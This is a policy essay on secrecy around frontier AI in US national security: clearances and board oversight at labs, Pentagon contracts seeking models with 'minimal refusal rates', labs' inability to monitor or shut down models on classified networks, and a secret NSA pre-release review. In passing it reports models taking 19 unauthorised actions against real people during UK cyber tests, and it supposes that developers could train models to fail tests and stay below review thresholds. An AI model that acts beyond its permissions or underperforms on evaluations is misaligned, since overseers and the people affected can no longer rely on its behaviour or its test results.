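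Before it signs, the lab can negotiate a contract clause that requires safety tests on the specially trained model, so that the people who run those tests have a need to know. Without such a clause, the safety team may test only the commercial version, and the specially trained model could behave quite differently after training on secret data.

A cleared tester who found a serious flaw would also have few people to tell. She could report it to the chief executive or the government customer, but she could not explain it to an uncleared head of safety. If she advised against release, the head of safety would have to support or overrule her without knowing her reasons.

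### The duty to monitor

Directors of Delaware companies normally have a right to company information that one of the state's courts called "essentially unfettered", as Verstein notes. They also have a duty to monitor the company, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case. Directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board, or if they knowingly ignore its warnings. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against directors of an ice-cream maker after a listeria outbreak killed three people. The board allegedly had no system for monitoring food safety, which was critical to the business.

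Some scholars want to extend this duty to national security. Slawotsky (2024) argues that security risks can also be "mission critical". Directors who failed to monitor them would then breach their duty of loyalty, and would lose the courts' usual deference to business decisions and the right to have the company cover their losses. *Corporate Governance as National Security Strategy* (2026) likewise treats *Caremark* as a way to turn national-security risks into obligations for boards.

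These arguments concern directors who neglect the country's security. Excluded directors have a different problem, because secret government work may create risks to the company or the public that they cannot see. *Caremark* probably requires little of them, since the duty is to make an honest effort and Delaware law lets directors rely in good faith on officers and committees. If the board sets up a cleared committee and asks it for regular unclassified reports, the excluded directors have probably done enough, because they cannot knowingly ignore a warning that never reached them.

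The law therefore gives excluded directors a reason to set up a committee but not much reason to press it for answers. A shareholder who wanted to sue would first have to find evidence that the committee had ignored a danger, and that evidence might be classified.

According to the agreement template that Verstein obtained, federal requirements override outside directors' state-law duties to the company and its shareholders. The directors are to serve the company "in a manner believed to be in the U.S. national interest". In principle, they could support a tiny gain in security at enormous cost to shareholders. Verstein describes the state-law duties as "purportedly" overridden, and this caution seems right, because a Delaware court might not accept the clause.

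### Whether cleared outside directors are better monitors

Cleared outside directors have some advantages over ordinary independent directors. They can read much more, have no previous tie to the company, meet government officials at least once a year, and are hard for management to remove. Removing one generally requires the agency's approval, and a former senior official told Verstein of no removals in five years. The invented lab has an admiral who can see some of its classified work only because a foreign fund invested in it. Without that investment, the rule would not have required a cleared outsider.

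How well these directors do the job is much less certain. Verstein found that 19% of companies with FOCI arrangements earned a "commendable" security rating in 2014, compared with 17% across the defence industry in 2012. But in a 2011 Pentagon report, 1.7% of FOCI companies had poor ratings, compared with 0.7% of others. Neither comparison isolates the directors' effect, because FOCI companies also receive closer inspection and may pose greater risks in the first place.

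Individual cases are more worrying. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found one proxy holder whose consulting firm did substantial business with the foreign investor. Another became the company's chief executive, at nearly six times his pay as a proxy holder, and kept both posts after officials found out. BAE, a contractor on the F-35 fighter, withheld security reports from the government for two years despite having a board of this kind.

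The directors' competence also varies. Many are retired officers or intelligence officials with little business experience, and some sit on ten or more boards. One former senior officer could not use a laptop. The Defense Security Service (DSS), now DCSA, promised to consider the mix of skills on a board before approving nominees, and to withdraw approval from some directors who were no longer suitable. These changes are sensible, but a lab would also need someone who understood machine learning.

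The main limitation is the outside director's role, which government training material describes as acting "on behalf of the US government". The security committee's duty is to keep secrets safe, so if an agency used a lab's model unlawfully but stored it as required, the director could still report full compliance. A cleared director with a duty to the public would have more reason to object, but DCSA's instruments do not create such a duty.

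### Labs under a trust or nonprofit

Some labs answer to a body meant to put the public interest ahead of profit. *Anthropic's S-1*, a piece by Augment on an investment site, describes five trustees with no financial stake who ultimately elect most of Anthropic's board. OpenAI's 2025 reorganisation gave its nonprofit foundation the power to appoint the directors of its for-profit company.

The definition of key management includes people with "direct or indirect authority" over a cleared company's affairs. DCSA could reasonably apply it to trustees who choose most of the directors, and would then have to clear them or accept their exclusion. A similar rule for nuclear work, reproduced by FindLaw, lists trustees among those a company may exclude. The standard resolution in Part 117 also has a blank for an entity's name, so a subsidiary's board could exclude its entire parent organisation.

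Excluded trustees would have to judge the directors without knowing about some of the company's most important work. The resolution would also have to affirm that these trustees could not harm the performance of classified contracts, which is hard to reconcile with their power to replace most of the board. Clearing one or two trustees would reduce this problem, but those trustees would still need access to the particular work and could not tell the others what they had read.

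### What investors learn

Section 13(b)(2) of the Securities Exchange Act requires public companies to keep accurate books and maintain accounting controls. Section 13(b)(3), which Congress added in 1977, allows an exception for national security. The head of an agency responsible for the matter must issue a specific written directive under presidential authority, and the company must be cooperating with that agency head. The directive must state the facts that justify it, and it expires after a year unless the agency head renews it. In 2006 President George W. Bush delegated authority over such directives to the Director of National Intelligence.

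A directive from an agency head might let a lab record an intelligence agency's payment in a way that hides the customer. The directive exempts the lab only from rules on record-keeping and accounting controls, so it does not permit the lab to defraud investors. Each October, agency heads must send a summary of their directives to the House and Senate intelligence committees. Shareholders do not receive the summary, and an outside auditor may have little chance of noticing that the books are incomplete.

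Separate securities rules keep classified information out of a prospectus. Verstein found that companies with FOCI boards disclosed very few details in their filings. The government refused to release a list of the companies or their directors, arguing that spies and terrorists could use it.

SpaceX, which owns the AI lab xAI, reports in the *S-1/A* it filed for its 2026 share offering that about one-fifth of its 2025 revenue came from federal agencies. Its discussion of that business does not separate classified work from the rest. SpaceX warns that without the required facility and personal clearances, it could lose existing contracts and be unable to bid for some classified programmes. Investors can tell from this that secrecy affects revenue, but not whether the directors who approve the work know what it involves.

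Shareholders who suspected that the directors knew too little might struggle to do anything about it. In a letter about SpaceX's proposed governance terms, the Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026), which represents large asset owners, warned that limits on shareholder lawsuits, combined with other provisions, would leave public investors with "little ability to hold the board and management accountable". CII's objections were unrelated to classified work.

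## AI contracts on classified networks

A lab with clearances must still agree with the government on what its model may do. Since 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has negotiated those terms with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Public information about the agreements suggests that the department has wide freedom to use the models and that the labs have few ways to check how it uses them.

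### From prototypes to classified use

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the department. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version for national-security customers, on the platforms of Anthropic's partners, including Palantir, whose Maven Smart System helps soldiers find and choose targets.

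The Intercept reports that the prototypes from the July 2025 agreements became the basis for tools the department now runs on its classified networks. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his staff to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. OpenAI signed an agreement for classified networks on February 27. In May the department announced agreements with eight companies for "lawful operational use", though DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight were already authorised to operate on classified networks.

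Anthropic refused the new terms and was not among the eight. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said the department had come to see reliance on any one partner as "irresponsible". Vincent reports that by September the department had long since moved all its Maven work to other companies' models. Michael said that soldiers liked the newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude, though he had an obvious interest in saying so.

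### What the labs agreed to do

The contract documents that The Intercept reported on in September 2026 describe something closer to a joint project than a sale. The Pentagon could share test data, threat briefings and its plans for adopting AI with the labs. The labs agreed to comment on those plans, so they would be advising a customer on its strategy for buying their products. Google was to teach seminars on responsible AI, and all four companies were to join the Pentagon in tabletop exercises, in which participants work through an invented crisis. The aim was to keep refining the models for work such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

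The labs' risk forecasts are meant to keep new models from taking the department by surprise. It makes sense to ask the labs because nobody else knows as much about their unreleased models. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that the labs have so far offered little evidence for their forecasts and favoured risks that suit them, such as an AI arms race with other countries. If the forecasts stay secret, outsiders will also be unable to compare them with what later happens.

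OpenAI's February agreement allows its engineers into military commands to help government staff install and use its system. These engineers could learn more about how soldiers use the model than anyone at OpenAI's headquarters. The agreement also has a blacked-out section titled "System Oversight". The Google and xAI documents have no similar section, but this may mean little, because the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks.

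### The request for "minimal refusal rates"

One version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003, called for the company to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", which it defined as models for national-security uses with "minimal refusal rates". A model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks, often because the lab trained it to. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that OpenAI agreed to an expanded P00003 in a separate document, which both sides signed on February 6, 2026.

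OpenAI says it rejected that phrase when the department proposed it in a draft, and that the department removed it before anyone signed.

The government's account changed several times. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the released document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation. A Pentagon official, Trevor Tiedeman, suggested the document might be a draft, promised a full explanation, and then stopped replying. Days later the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the department would share the correct one, but did not say when. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase appears in no "active" contract with OpenAI.

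OpenAI's account is plausible, since agencies do misfile drafts, and it matches the government's final position. But The Intercept had asked for final documents only, and nobody had marked this one as a draft. Neither side gave the outlet the signed text. The government blacked out the entire section under the same heading in the February 27 agreement. OpenAI says the wording came from the department, so outsiders know what the department asked for, but they cannot tell what OpenAI accepted.

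The government can have good reasons to want fewer refusals. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. A military planner will also have legitimate questions about airstrikes that a public chatbot should not answer. Khlaaf takes the phrase to mean a model with few or no safeguards. The wording allows either reading because it does not distinguish mistaken refusals from those the lab intended as limits. That distinction matters on a classified network because refusals are one of the few safeguards that work when the lab cannot monitor how its model is used.

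### What a lab can no longer see

Suppose a contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans, and an analyst uploads two million phone locations and asks a model who visited a certain address.

On a lab's commercial service, the request would pass through systems the lab controls. Anthropic's commercial safeguards can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Staff could look at the customer's other requests, ask for an explanation, and close the account.

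On a government network, the lab loses these abilities one after another. The California court's account of Claude Gov, which the government did not dispute on these points, is the most detailed public description:

1. **Testing.** Cloud providers and the department test each new model before approving it for use. Anthropic neither conducts nor supervises the tests, and only responds to the department's feedback and requests.
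2. **Prompts and logs.** Anthropic cannot view the department's prompts, so it would not know that the analyst had asked the question.
3. **Misuse detection.** A monitoring tool gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the tool cannot stop the model.
4. **Intervention.** Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down the model once the department has deployed it. To change anything, it must train a replacement, which goes through the same tests.
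5. **Verification.** Anthropic's usage policy is therefore "a purely contractual limit", with no technical means of enforcement.

Anthropic might not be able to tell from the prompt alone whether the analyst had broken the contract. It would also have to find out whether the phones belonged to Americans, what legal authority the analyst had, and what the agency did with the answer. Each of those facts could be classified, and the lab's employees might lack the "need to know" required to see them.

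The lab also can no longer see its model's unintentional errors. If Claude misread satellite photographs in a way that never came up in testing, Anthropic could correct the fault only after someone in government noticed and reported it.

The remaining option for a lab is to ask how its technology was used, but the government can hold the questions against it. In January 2026 American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes from a federal appeals court's opinion on what followed. According to press reports in the case file, Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir about the role of Anthropic's technology in the operation. Michael wrote that an Anthropic executive's questions about a sensitive operation had "raised material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop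 working. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that the company did not object to the use. Michael's memo still listed the questioning as one reason to treat Anthropic as a security risk.

### The safeguards companies say they keep

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) criticises labs that rely mainly on usage policies and describes several additional protections. The table compares these with Claude Gov's protections.

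| Safeguard | Lab | What it could detect or prevent | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | Both | Requests that look forbidden | Forbidden work split into harmless-looking steps |
| Risk scores held by the government | Anthropic | Suspicious prompts, if officials review them | Anything officials decide not to pursue |
| Classifiers (automated filters) that the lab runs | OpenAI | Suspicious prompts and answers | The user's legal authority and later actions |
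| Cleared engineers working with the military | OpenAI | Misuse in projects they work on | Other units, and compartments they cannot enter |
| Cleared safety researchers | OpenAI | Faults in the model or its filters | Uses the government does not let them examine |
| Cloud-only deployment | OpenAI | Installation of the model on a drone | A remote model's part in choosing targets |
| Usage terms | Both | Nothing directly, but a known breach gives grounds to end the contract | Any breach that nobody reports |

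The classifiers are the most promising item. OpenAI says they are part of a system that will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines. If cleared employees can read the alerts, OpenAI can see much more than Anthropic could. But OpenAI does not explain in its post who receives the alerts, whether it can keep logs, or whether the filters work inside compartments. In a leaked memo, Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater", though he was writing about a rival hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic.

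An engineer who saw a forbidden use would provide better evidence than an alert, because she might understand what the use was for. But she would face the same restrictions as any other cleared employee about whom she could tell.

The contract's wording limits what these safeguards could prove. OpenAI's agreement permits "all lawful purposes", and its limit on autonomous weapons applies where law, regulation or department policy already requires human control. A March amendment bars anyone from "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. A classifier might detect American phone numbers in a file, but it could not determine what the analyst intended. The amendment also covers commercially bought personal data, which is an improvement, and the department affirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency would need a separate agreement.

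OpenAI adds that the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, so later changes to those rules would not loosen the contract's limits. This protection helps if OpenAI learns of a breach. Its stated remedy would then be to end the contract, a drastic step that a company might hesitate to take over one incident.

Google appears to have less leverage. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reports that Google's agreement gives it no "right to control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". More than 600 employees had urged chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified work. Google says it remains committed to the view that nobody should use AI for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. That public commitment does not let Google inspect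 what the Pentagon does.

### Who decides, and who can check

Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department had operated under both for about two years and had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance during that time. In February 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses". When it refused, he declared it a supply chain risk under two statutes, a designation that bars a company from supplying military systems.

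The department's case starts from democratic accountability. Voters elect the president, who commands the armed forces, and Congress writes the laws on surveillance and war, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations and said other vendors would never have it.

A senior official also made a practical argument in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026), saying that Anthropic's two categories contained a large grey area and that the Pentagon could not negotiate each use with a vendor. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time for an exception. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for that call. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, describes the problem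 as operational uncertainty. He argues that a company may criticise the government or turn down its business, but should not reserve control over lawful uses of a tool the military depends on.

Much of this is persuasive, and Anthropic accepts part of it. Amodei wrote that the department makes military decisions, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. Khlaaf, a frequent critic of military AI, also worries about companies setting limits in war that are properly a state's responsibility. Anthropic replies that its model is not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that surveillance law predates what AI can do with large amounts of data. A manufacturer is well placed to make the technical judgment about reliability. The point about surveillance law is an argument for new legislation, and a contract is a poor substitute for legislation.

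The courts have disagreed about the department's response, but not about what Anthropic can see. In August 2026, the California court set aside one designation, finding that it was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. By then the government had retreated from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access. S&P Global's *Judge signals skepticism of Anthropic blacklisting by Pentagon* reports that the government conceded it had no evidence Anthropic could update a model on Pentagon systems without consent, but said an audit was under way.

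In September the appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that the military will need new versions of Claude and that Anthropic, which shapes each one through training, could restrict the model's functions before delivery. Under the statute, the company's good intentions did not matter. The dissenting judge warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor becomes a risk if it is "willing and able to enforce" limits that the department finds unreasonable (quoted in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities*, 2026, by CCIA, a technology trade association). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case. In late November, Morse (2026) thought the court probably would, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*

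If the ruling stands, labs will have reason to avoid building effective safeguards. OpenAI says it runs and updates filters on a live military system, which would give it more power to block a request than Anthropic had over a model it could not alter. The department accepted that arrangement, but under the majority's reasoning it might later treat the same filters as a supply chain risk.

The argument that elected government should decide how the military uses AI also depends on elected officials knowing what the military does, since legislators cannot decide whether to forbid a use they have not been told about. Pentagon lawyers will usually be the first to judge whether a use is lawful, and on a classified network few people outside the Pentagon can review that judgment. The Brennan Center for Justice reports that the Pentagon's inventories of AI systems are secret, and that Congress often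 lacks even basic information about which systems the military is adopting and whether their use follows the laws of war.

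## Classified government review of frontier models

The Pentagon's contracts cover models the government has decided to use, but federal agencies also examine frontier models before public release, whether or not the government plans to buy them. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a civilian testing unit in the Commerce Department, was already doing this under voluntary agreements with labs. In June 2026, section 3 of Executive Order 14409 called for a new review in which an intelligence agency has a central role. Most of the review's rules are secret.

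### What section 3 sets up

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create two things.

The agencies had to create a "classified benchmarking process", a set of secret tests of how well AI models can carry out advanced cyber operations. They also had to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director has the final say after consulting other officials. The loose wording seems to let the director decide both the threshold and which models exceed it.

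The other was a voluntary framework for developers, with three steps:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
2. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

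Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to partners, although news reports often describe them as a wait before public release. If the partners then had the model to themselves for two weeks, the public could get it 44 days after the government did. The order sets no deadline for telling a developer whether its model is covered, and it doesn't explain what happens if reviewers find something alarming on day 29. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) calls for a maximum review period, after which the developer may release the model unless the government invokes a specific legal power.

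The review covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside it. Section 3 also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review may leave gaps if major developers decline to take part.

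### What the order classifies and what the White House withholds

Section 3 of the order uses the word "classified" only once, before "benchmarking process", so the content of the tests is secret. It is less clear whether the threshold is also classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) describes it as classified, which makes sense if the threshold comes out of the secret process.

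The order does not make the voluntary framework secret. The White House announced that it had finished the framework by the August deadline but would not reveal the contents. An official told Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

| Part of the review | Does the order classify it? | What outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the tests | Yes | That they measure cyber capabilities |
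| Threshold | Apparently | Almost nothing |
| A model's scores | Apparently, though officials may share them with developers and researchers | What a company or the government chooses to announce |
| Voluntary framework | No | An outline from people briefed on it |
| Trusted partners | No | That there were roughly 100 in early August, by De Mooy's count, with no published criteria |
| Length and outcome of reviews | No | What companies or unnamed officials have disclosed |

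On August 4, officials presented the framework to a group of companies that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). Officials did not let anyone scan or photograph the document. The companies have had to work largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

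*Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), an Axios report, describes the framework based on accounts from people briefed on it. The framework covers closed-source models, whose developers keep the weights private, if they have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and pose national-security risks. It does not clearly define either of these last two criteria. Open models are exempt, though Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials were considering adding them.

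During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access to it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, interprets "employees" to include the developer's own staff. If she is right, a lab's safety researchers could lose access to a model in the last weeks before launch, when they might still be testing it. But the rule would also help by limiting how much a lab could use a risky model internally before anyone outside had checked it.

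The White House withheld the framework without classifying it, so it did not have to meet any of the conditions for classification, and the panel that hears classification appeals has no marking to review. But withholding is easier to reverse than classification. The president's staff could give the framework to any congressional aide without checking for a clearance. A company employee who described it to a reporter would probably risk breaking a nondisclosure agreement but face much less danger of prosecution than someone who leaked the tests.

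Secrecy may also discourage companies from joining a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reports fears that companies that had not been briefed would not submit models because they knew too little about the process. Officials nevertheless told companies that they planned a public event to promote the framework. In September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework but accepted that he might have good reason to withhold parts of it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). The White House still had not released it as of mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

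### The review in practice

The government made its first major intervention without the framework, which officials were still writing. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) traces the dispute to a warning from Amazon, an Anthropic investor, about a way around the models' safeguards. Cybersecurity experts later disputed the warning. Public access returned after about 20 days, once Anthropic had worked with the government to strengthen the models' security.

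This looks like the compulsory licensing that the order disclaims, but the disclaimer is narrow. It provides only that nothing "in this section" authorises licensing, and another section preserves agencies' existing legal powers, including export control.

OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on June 26, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company was working with the government towards general release. The administration then approved a broad launch, which took place on July 9. In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that the action against Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer. OpenAI may have had its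 own reasons to be cautious, but a government request is hard to refuse two weeks after a competitor has lost its main product.

The public meanwhile lost a source of information. CAISI had published assessments of AI models, including one of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in May. In June, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected in the U.S. Senate's *CAISI Letter* (2026). He praised the NSA's expertise but argued that open findings help other researchers, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. An assessment of a Chinese company's openly available model seems unlikely to reveal any secrets.

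Officials could easily stop publishing because little obliged them to continue. According to the Congressional Research Service, the earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to new models but did not provide for public transparency.

On August 3, Democratic senators Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly asked the administration to explain its policy on restricting access to advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). Warner was the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, so if anyone in his party had received a full private explanation, he probably would have. He may have signed because he had not received one, or only to make the question public.

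The senators argued in the U.S. Senate's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026) that a "black-box" process could push customers towards Chinese models, noting that one Chinese lab's share price had nearly doubled while Anthropic's models were under export controls. Their stronger argument was constitutional. They told the administration that it must keep Congress "fully apprised" of how it uses its power to control exports, because Congress delegated that power, CyberScoop reported. They asked for an answer within 30 days and, according to MeriTalk, for help in writing a public framework into law. Members of Congress have since proposed several bills that would do this.

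In October, Trump put the intelligence community in charge of coordinating AI policy more broadly. He chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a task force he called the "Super Intelligence Force". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that it answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who had argued that Anthropic was a security risk. Trump said the group would consult consumers and religious organisations, so not all its work will be secret. Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026) describes its focus as using current law to make AI companies behave responsibly. This approach does not require the administration to seek anything from Congress.

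### Rejected models and paused research

In December, reporting revealed that the government had intervened more often than was publicly known. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reported that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased models and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models". He compared the arrangement to a secret regulatory regime.

VandeHei does not name the rejected models or give dates. Some of the "several" may be the Anthropic models that the government openly restricted in June. He also does not explain what rejection means in a voluntary scheme. Officials may have threatened export controls, or they may only have advised against release and the lab agreed. Outsiders cannot tell which happened, so they cannot tell whether the government is regulating the labs or advising them.

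His report is more specific about encryption, the mathematics that keeps bank transfers and private messages secret. Since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that their AI was making unexpectedly fast progress on the problems that protect encrypted data. The companies had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power, and the administration asked them to pause.

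A Reuters report a day later, carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), found that all three had done so. Anthropic had held back since October, and Google's research came to a near standstill in November. According to two unnamed sources, the NSA was also considering rules that would:

- require government clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry
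- give the NSA a first look at significant code-breaking findings
- limit what commercial users can do to find weaknesses in encryption

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them. One source said the government might classify the work of some foreign cryptographers, who would then lose access to it.

The NSA would have trouble imposing classification by itself, because the government has little power to classify private research. But a lab could agree to give the NSA a first look on terms that let the agency control the findings. OpenAI, at least, seems unlikely to resist, since Altman said on a podcast that the government was right to decide "who sees what when" in code-breaking research.

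The case for secrecy is unusually good here. Anyone who learned to break a widely used form of encryption could read other people's messages until everyone replaced it. Intelligence officials also feared that China might steal the labs' work. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that the effort would fail because foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. He is probably right in the long run, but even a few months' delay could be valuable if banks and governments used it to upgrade their encryption.

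But they had to know about the problem to upgrade. Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*, reports that the NSA issued a public alert on December 2 and said that adversaries were already collecting data to unlock later. Any data they collected between the labs' first private warnings and that alert may now be impossible to protect. VandeHei adds that the alert came sooner than the companies had expected, and he considers the whole effort smart. His account supports the view that officials took the danger seriously, but it doesn't settle whether they could have safely warned the public earlier, such as in September.

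### Objections to secret standards

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, objected in June that most lab employees have no security clearance. If the threshold is secret, the people training a model may not know whether the order covers it. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* raises the same possibility (Hickok, 2026).

Suppose a researcher notices halfway through training that a model has become much better at finding software flaws. Her company can ask the NSA whether the model is covered, but the answer may go only to a cleared executive. If the answer is classified, he can't tell her why the company has postponed the launch or revoked her access to the model. She also can't warn him that the NSA's tests have missed something, because she doesn't know what they measure.

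More broadly, Hickok objects that an intelligence agency now makes the kind of decisions that other regulators make in public. Agencies that approve drugs or set vehicle safety rules publish their criteria and keep records that courts and outside experts can eventually examine. The order doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office a role.

The NSA also has an interest in the models it judges. In April it was already using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so it has an obvious use for a powerful hacking model and might prefer that few others have it. Nobody has produced evidence that this interest has swayed a decision, but such evidence would be hard to find because the criteria and results are secret.

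Conner worries more about the White House. He imagines the administration secretly naming the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election, but not the Democratic National Committee. He also imagines a president blocking one company's model while approving a model from a competitor in which the president's family has invested. Conner concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Publishing the threshold would do little to prevent the first abuse, which would lie in the choice of partners. Publishing a list of partners and the reasons for choosing them would help much more.

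*The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (Londoño, 2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that testing should give the public a second opinion on a lab's safety claims, and that secrecy defeats this purpose because people can't rely on an evaluation they never see.

Reed Albergotti of Semafor gives the best reply to the objection that secrecy defeats the purpose of the review. He thinks the real purpose is to give the government a head start in preparing for new capabilities, both for defence and for its own cyber operations, and that it would want to keep such work private anyway. If he is right, secrecy doesn't defeat the purpose, but a lab shouldn't cite the review as proof that its model is safe, and the public shouldn't be reassured by it.

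### How far the case for secrecy reaches

Hickok, Londoño and De Mooy all acknowledge reasons to keep some details of the tests secret. Developers who saw the questions could train a model on the answers, or train it to fail and stay below the threshold. A foreign intelligence service could use them to work out which kinds of attack the NSA cannot detect. These are strong reasons to hide the content of the tests.

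The reasons for classifying assessment methods are much weaker reasons to hide the threshold for a review. An adversary would learn almost nothing from a numerical cut-off, such as 62 points out of 100 on a secret test, though it would not help a researcher either. Researchers need a description of the abilities that trigger a review, such as breaking into a defended company network without human help. De Mooy points out that export-control rules have worked this way for decades. The government published limits on encryption strength and hardware performance so that companies knew their obligations, and kept its assessment methods classified.

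She admits that simple published thresholds have flaws. An earlier federal rule set one at 10²⁶ operations of training computation. Training computation is easy to measure, but a developer can stay just below the threshold or add dangerous abilities later with a small amount of extra training.

Keeping the threshold secret to prevent this kind of evasion makes little sense in a voluntary scheme, because a developer who wants to avoid review can simply not take part. It makes sense only if labs feel they have no choice, which Conner alleges and the order disclaims.

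Classifying the results of tests is harder to justify than classifying the tests themselves. Samuel Hammond, a colleague of Ball's, notes that labs already publish findings about cyber and biological risks without revealing the tests. He would have a civilian agency lead the reviews and put the sensitive findings in a confidential annex. Foreign governments also publish results. Nolan reports that the UK's AI Security Institute disclosed that two American models took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's Mythos 5, which American officials had reviewed only weeks earlier, took 17 of them.

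Some results should still be withheld for a time. If reviewers find that a model can break into hospital systems of a certain make, the hospitals need time to fix those systems before anyone else hears about it. Officials can publish a conclusion without the method, as the NSA did in its encryption warning, which told people to upgrade without explaining how to exploit the weakness. Even so, Reuters reports that the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, fell dramatically after the warning, and the news may also have encouraged other people to look for the same flaw.

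De Mooy proposes that the government at least publish how many models it reviews each year, how long the reviews take and what it decides. An attacker would gain little from most of this. But announcing that a model was rejected would tell foreign spies which lab has something worth stealing. There are so few leading labs that spies might guess which one it was even from annual totals. The government could tell congressional committees about rejections immediately and the public later.

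The classified benchmark may also contain less than its secrecy suggests. Ball guessed in June that officials were classifying it because they could not agree on anything better than a limit on computation. In September, a person familiar with the framework told Axios that its definition of a covered model amounts to "you know what I mean". The NSA may have a precise threshold that this person has never seen. If it doesn't, nobody has decided whether the order covers the researcher's model, so a clearance would not help her find out.

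## Special access programs and compartments

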